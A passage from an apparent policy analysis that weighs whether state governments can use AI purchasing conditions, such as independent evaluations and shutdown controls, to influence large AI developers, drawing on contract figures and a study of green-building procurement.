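Of the three conditions, the evaluation is the most likely to help other customers. If the evaluator finds a fault in the base model, the developer will probably repair it in the version that everyone uses. The cut-off helps only the benefits agency, which is all the agency needs it to do. A state is very unlikely to slow a developer's research through its purchases.

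### What the contracts are worth

Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Even a $50 million contract, which is a generous assumption, would be about 0.07% of that.

Real contracts can be much smaller. Massachusetts is giving an assistant based on ChatGPT to about 40,000 executive branch employees. Its three-year contract with OpenAI costs roughly $4.3 million a year, according to CommonWealth Beacon's *What it means that a state AI assistant will handle your data*. That is about half an hour of OpenAI's revenue, at $70 billion a year.

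| Purchase | Value per year | Share of $70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts contract | $4.3 million | 0.006% |
| Invented state contract | $50 million | 0.07% |
| Fifty states that each pay as much as Massachusetts | $215 million | 0.3% |
| ChatGPT licences for all US public workers at the normal price | $4.1 billion | 5.9% |

The last row uses figures from OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), which gives a normal licence fee of $15 per user per month and a public workforce of about 23 million. The row is an upper limit on total licence fees, because governments are unlikely to buy a licence for every public employee.

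Figures for total state spending on AI are incomplete. GovSpend, which sells procurement data, found about $200 million in purchase orders for agentic AI. That is roughly 0.1% of the $160.2 billion that state and local governments were expected to spend on all information technology in 2026, according to Government Technology's *What Will State and Local Government Spend on IT in 2026?* (2026). Total AI spending is higher because, according to GovSpend, governments also spend significant sums on licences from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Anthropic.

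A government that provides only a tiny share of a developer's revenue can still get it to accept some conditions. A $200,000 evaluation would cost less than 5% of what Massachusetts pays in a year, so a sensible developer would accept it to keep the contract, whether its total revenue was $70 million or $70 billion. The government's share of revenue matters when a condition would disrupt the developer's other business, as the pause in training would.

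A developer may also refuse a condition on principle. Anthropic kept its two restrictions on military use although it risked losing a $200 million Pentagon contract, worth more than 15 times what Massachusetts will pay OpenAI over three years. Even a large contract doesn't guarantee compliance, though a request for a test report is much easier to accept than a demand to drop safeguards.

### Pooling, reuse and reputation

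Governments can get better terms by buying together. OpenAI bid $13 per seat per month for 10,000 seats but $7 for 40,000 (*Commonwealth of Massachusetts AI Assistant & Implementation Partner Response to questions*, 2025). On the larger order, the lower price saves $2.88 million a year, more than 14 times the assumed cost of an evaluation. A buyer offered such a discount could probably accept a slightly smaller one in return for an evaluator's report.

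So far, governments have mostly used this bargaining power to lower prices. In June 2026, California and Anthropic agreed on a 50% discount for state agencies, cities and counties, plus free training and technical help (CBS News' *California signs deal to bring Claude AI tools to government workers*). The state's chief information officer, Chris Given, said the aim of central purchasing was to get new tools "fast and for the best price" (EIN Presswire's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership*). Neither account mentions an independent evaluation or a shutdown control.

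In September, OpenAI offered every US government free licences and half-price usage until the end of 2028. The agreement includes GSA's AI terms, and a state that wants stronger safety terms would have to negotiate them separately. Free licences also leave the state with less payment to withhold if OpenAI breaches those terms. But because the agreement has no minimum order, an agency can leave at any time.

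Sharing evaluation reports could improve safety more than sharing a price list, because developers would more readily accept a costly requirement if one evaluation served several contracts. The $2 million evaluation of the base model would equal 47% of one $4.3 million annual contract, but 2.3% of 20 such contracts.

The effect of reputation is harder to measure. A bank or hospital might ask for the report that a state received, and a developer that refused to share it could look as if it were hiding something. OpenAI's willingness to waive its licence fee suggests that it wants public customers for more than the immediate revenue. But a developer can advertise its government customers without having met any safety condition, so a state that signs a contract before asking for tests has already given the developer much of the reputational benefit.

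Public buyers also want different things. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal contracts with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their descriptions. The Defense Department's contracts could be worth up to $90.7 billion, out of $91.8 billion for the whole government. That department also pressed Anthropic to remove restrictions. Requiring an evaluation or an agency-side shutdown control need not conflict with that demand, but a state that wanted the base model to refuse more requests would be competing with a much larger buyer.

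### What happened with green buildings

The best evidence that purchasing rules can change private behaviour comes from construction. LEED is a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings, run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. Some California cities required it for new municipal buildings but not private ones. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 to study whether private builders adopted it anyway.

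The cities with such rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel used population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses to match 26 of these cities with 180 similar ones that had no rule. They left out the four largest cities, which had no good match, and cities whose rules also applied to private builders.

Private builders registered 2.1 more buildings a year for LEED in the cities with a rule than in the matched cities, an increase of about 30%. The governments themselves registered 0.56 more, so nearly four extra private buildings accompanied each extra public one. In neighbouring cities without a rule, private registrations were 12% higher than in similar cities elsewhere. This makes it less likely that the increase came from officials favouring green projects when they issued building permits.

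The result is less certain than these figures suggest. When Simcoe and Toffel followed the same cities over time, private registrations grew faster after a rule took effect, but the change was statistically significant only in the neighbouring cities. Building professionals in those cities had also started earning LEED accreditation at a faster rate before the rules took effect. Public debate about the coming rules could explain this, but so could a regional trend that would have continued without the rules.

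Simcoe and Toffel argue that the rules broke a deadlock. Builders hesitated to use LEED because few architects and contractors knew it, and those professionals had little reason to learn it while few builders wanted it. A city's own projects guaranteed some demand. The effect was no larger in cities with greener voters, which suggests that the rules did more than make people aware of LEED.

AI purchasing shares some of the features that may have made this work:

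| Green building in California | AI purchasing |
|---|---|
| Government paid for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction | Weaker: all levels of government account for 12.3% of US technology spending, and a single state for far less |
| Certified buildings earned 3–5% higher rents | Uncertain: private customers may value an evaluation, but how much they would pay is unknown |
| About 90% of the purchasing rules named the same standard | Missing: states have not agreed on a standard evaluation |
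| The standard was new and still spreading | Present: independent evaluation of AI is also at an early stage |
| Specialists needed a reason to train | Present: evaluators are scarce, and steady demand could bring in more |

The technology share comes from Forrester's *The US Government Tech Market Enters A New Phase Of Change*. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about applying their results where government buys only a small share.

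The comparison suggests that purchasing conditions are more likely to increase the supply of evaluators than to change frontier models. If ten states promised regular work, a university or a testing company could hire staff to do it, and banks and hospitals could then use the same evaluators. The states would first have to agree on roughly the same tests.

Simcoe and Toffel also mention that a purchasing rule could backfire if it draws a sharp line between acceptable and unacceptable products, because some suppliers that would otherwise have done better may aim just above the line. The benefits agency's pass mark could have this effect. The agency can reduce the risk by giving extra points to bids from sellers whose agents exceed the minimum.

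### The cost to sellers and agencies

Evaluation costs burden small sellers most. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion article about New York City's proposed ban on unvalidated AI, argues that Google can hire another compliance team but a 14-person startup cannot. It predicts that small companies will block New York customers, delay their launches or never sell there.

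The article gives no examples of companies that have done this, but its point about fixed costs also applies to purchasing. If the benefits agency required a $200,000 report on the finished agent with each bid, a seller that won one bid in four would spend $800,000 on reports for every $1 million contract it won. Many sellers could not spread that cost across contracts, since 87% of the firms in the federal data of Denford and colleagues held only one or two AI contracts. Testing only the winning bidder's agent removes most of this cost.

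Nvidia warned that GSA's June draft would shut open models out of government contracts, Will reported. More than 230 companies signed a letter defending open models, arguing that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect and that open ones help users avoid depending on a single provider.

An agency can require an independent evaluation and a shutdown control on its own side without excluding open models, because neither needs the publisher's help. A contract is likely to exclude these models if it requires promises from a publisher that has no part in the sale, so the agency should place those duties on whoever runs the model.

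Bloomberg Government's commentary warns of "50 states with 50 procurement standards pulling in different directions". Apart from the legal questions, different standards would reduce the states' influence over developers. A developer that refuses a test required by 20 states risks losing 20 contracts, but if each state requires its own test, the developer can refuse the most expensive one and lose only one customer.

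Agencies may also have to wait longer for useful tools. If staff need 15 minutes for each of the benefits agency's 48,000 monthly claims, the agent could save up to 12,000 staff hours a month. At $40 an hour, a two-month delay would cost as much as $960,000, almost five times the price of the evaluation. This cost is probably the strongest objection to testing before use. The agency can reduce it by having staff approve the agent's decisions until the tests end, and by having the evaluator test each part of the agent as soon as it is ready.

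### How developers have responded so far

There seems to be no public example of a seller withdrawing a bid or changing a product because of the 2026 rules. The clearest reactions are the comments on GSA's June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members include federal contractors, warned of a "chilling effect" and argued that contractors "can only be responsible for matters within their control". Companies also warned that they might have to seek government business outside GSA, according to Will. These comments came from sellers that wanted a looser clause and so had a reason to exaggerate.

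The largest developers have kept selling to governments. Anthropic made its agreement with California while the state was still preparing its certifications, and OpenAI accepted GSA's AI terms in September. This suggests that the prospect of conditions did not deter them, but neither company had to pass an independent evaluation to get the business.

The lack of visible changes in developers' behavior is weak evidence that purchasing conditions don't work, because most of the conditions aren't yet in force. A company that decides not to bid also leaves no public record. Agencies could fill this gap by asking every company that requested a solicitation but did not bid to explain why, and by publishing the number of bids before and after they add a condition.

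Effects on the models will be harder to measure. Simcoe and Toffel could compare cities because each building stood in one place, but a developer usually sells the same model in every state. If Oregon's condition led a developer to improve that model for everyone, comparing Oregon with Idaho would show no difference. Researchers would learn more by checking whether evaluators found faults during state purchases, and whether developers then corrected them in the version sold to everyone.
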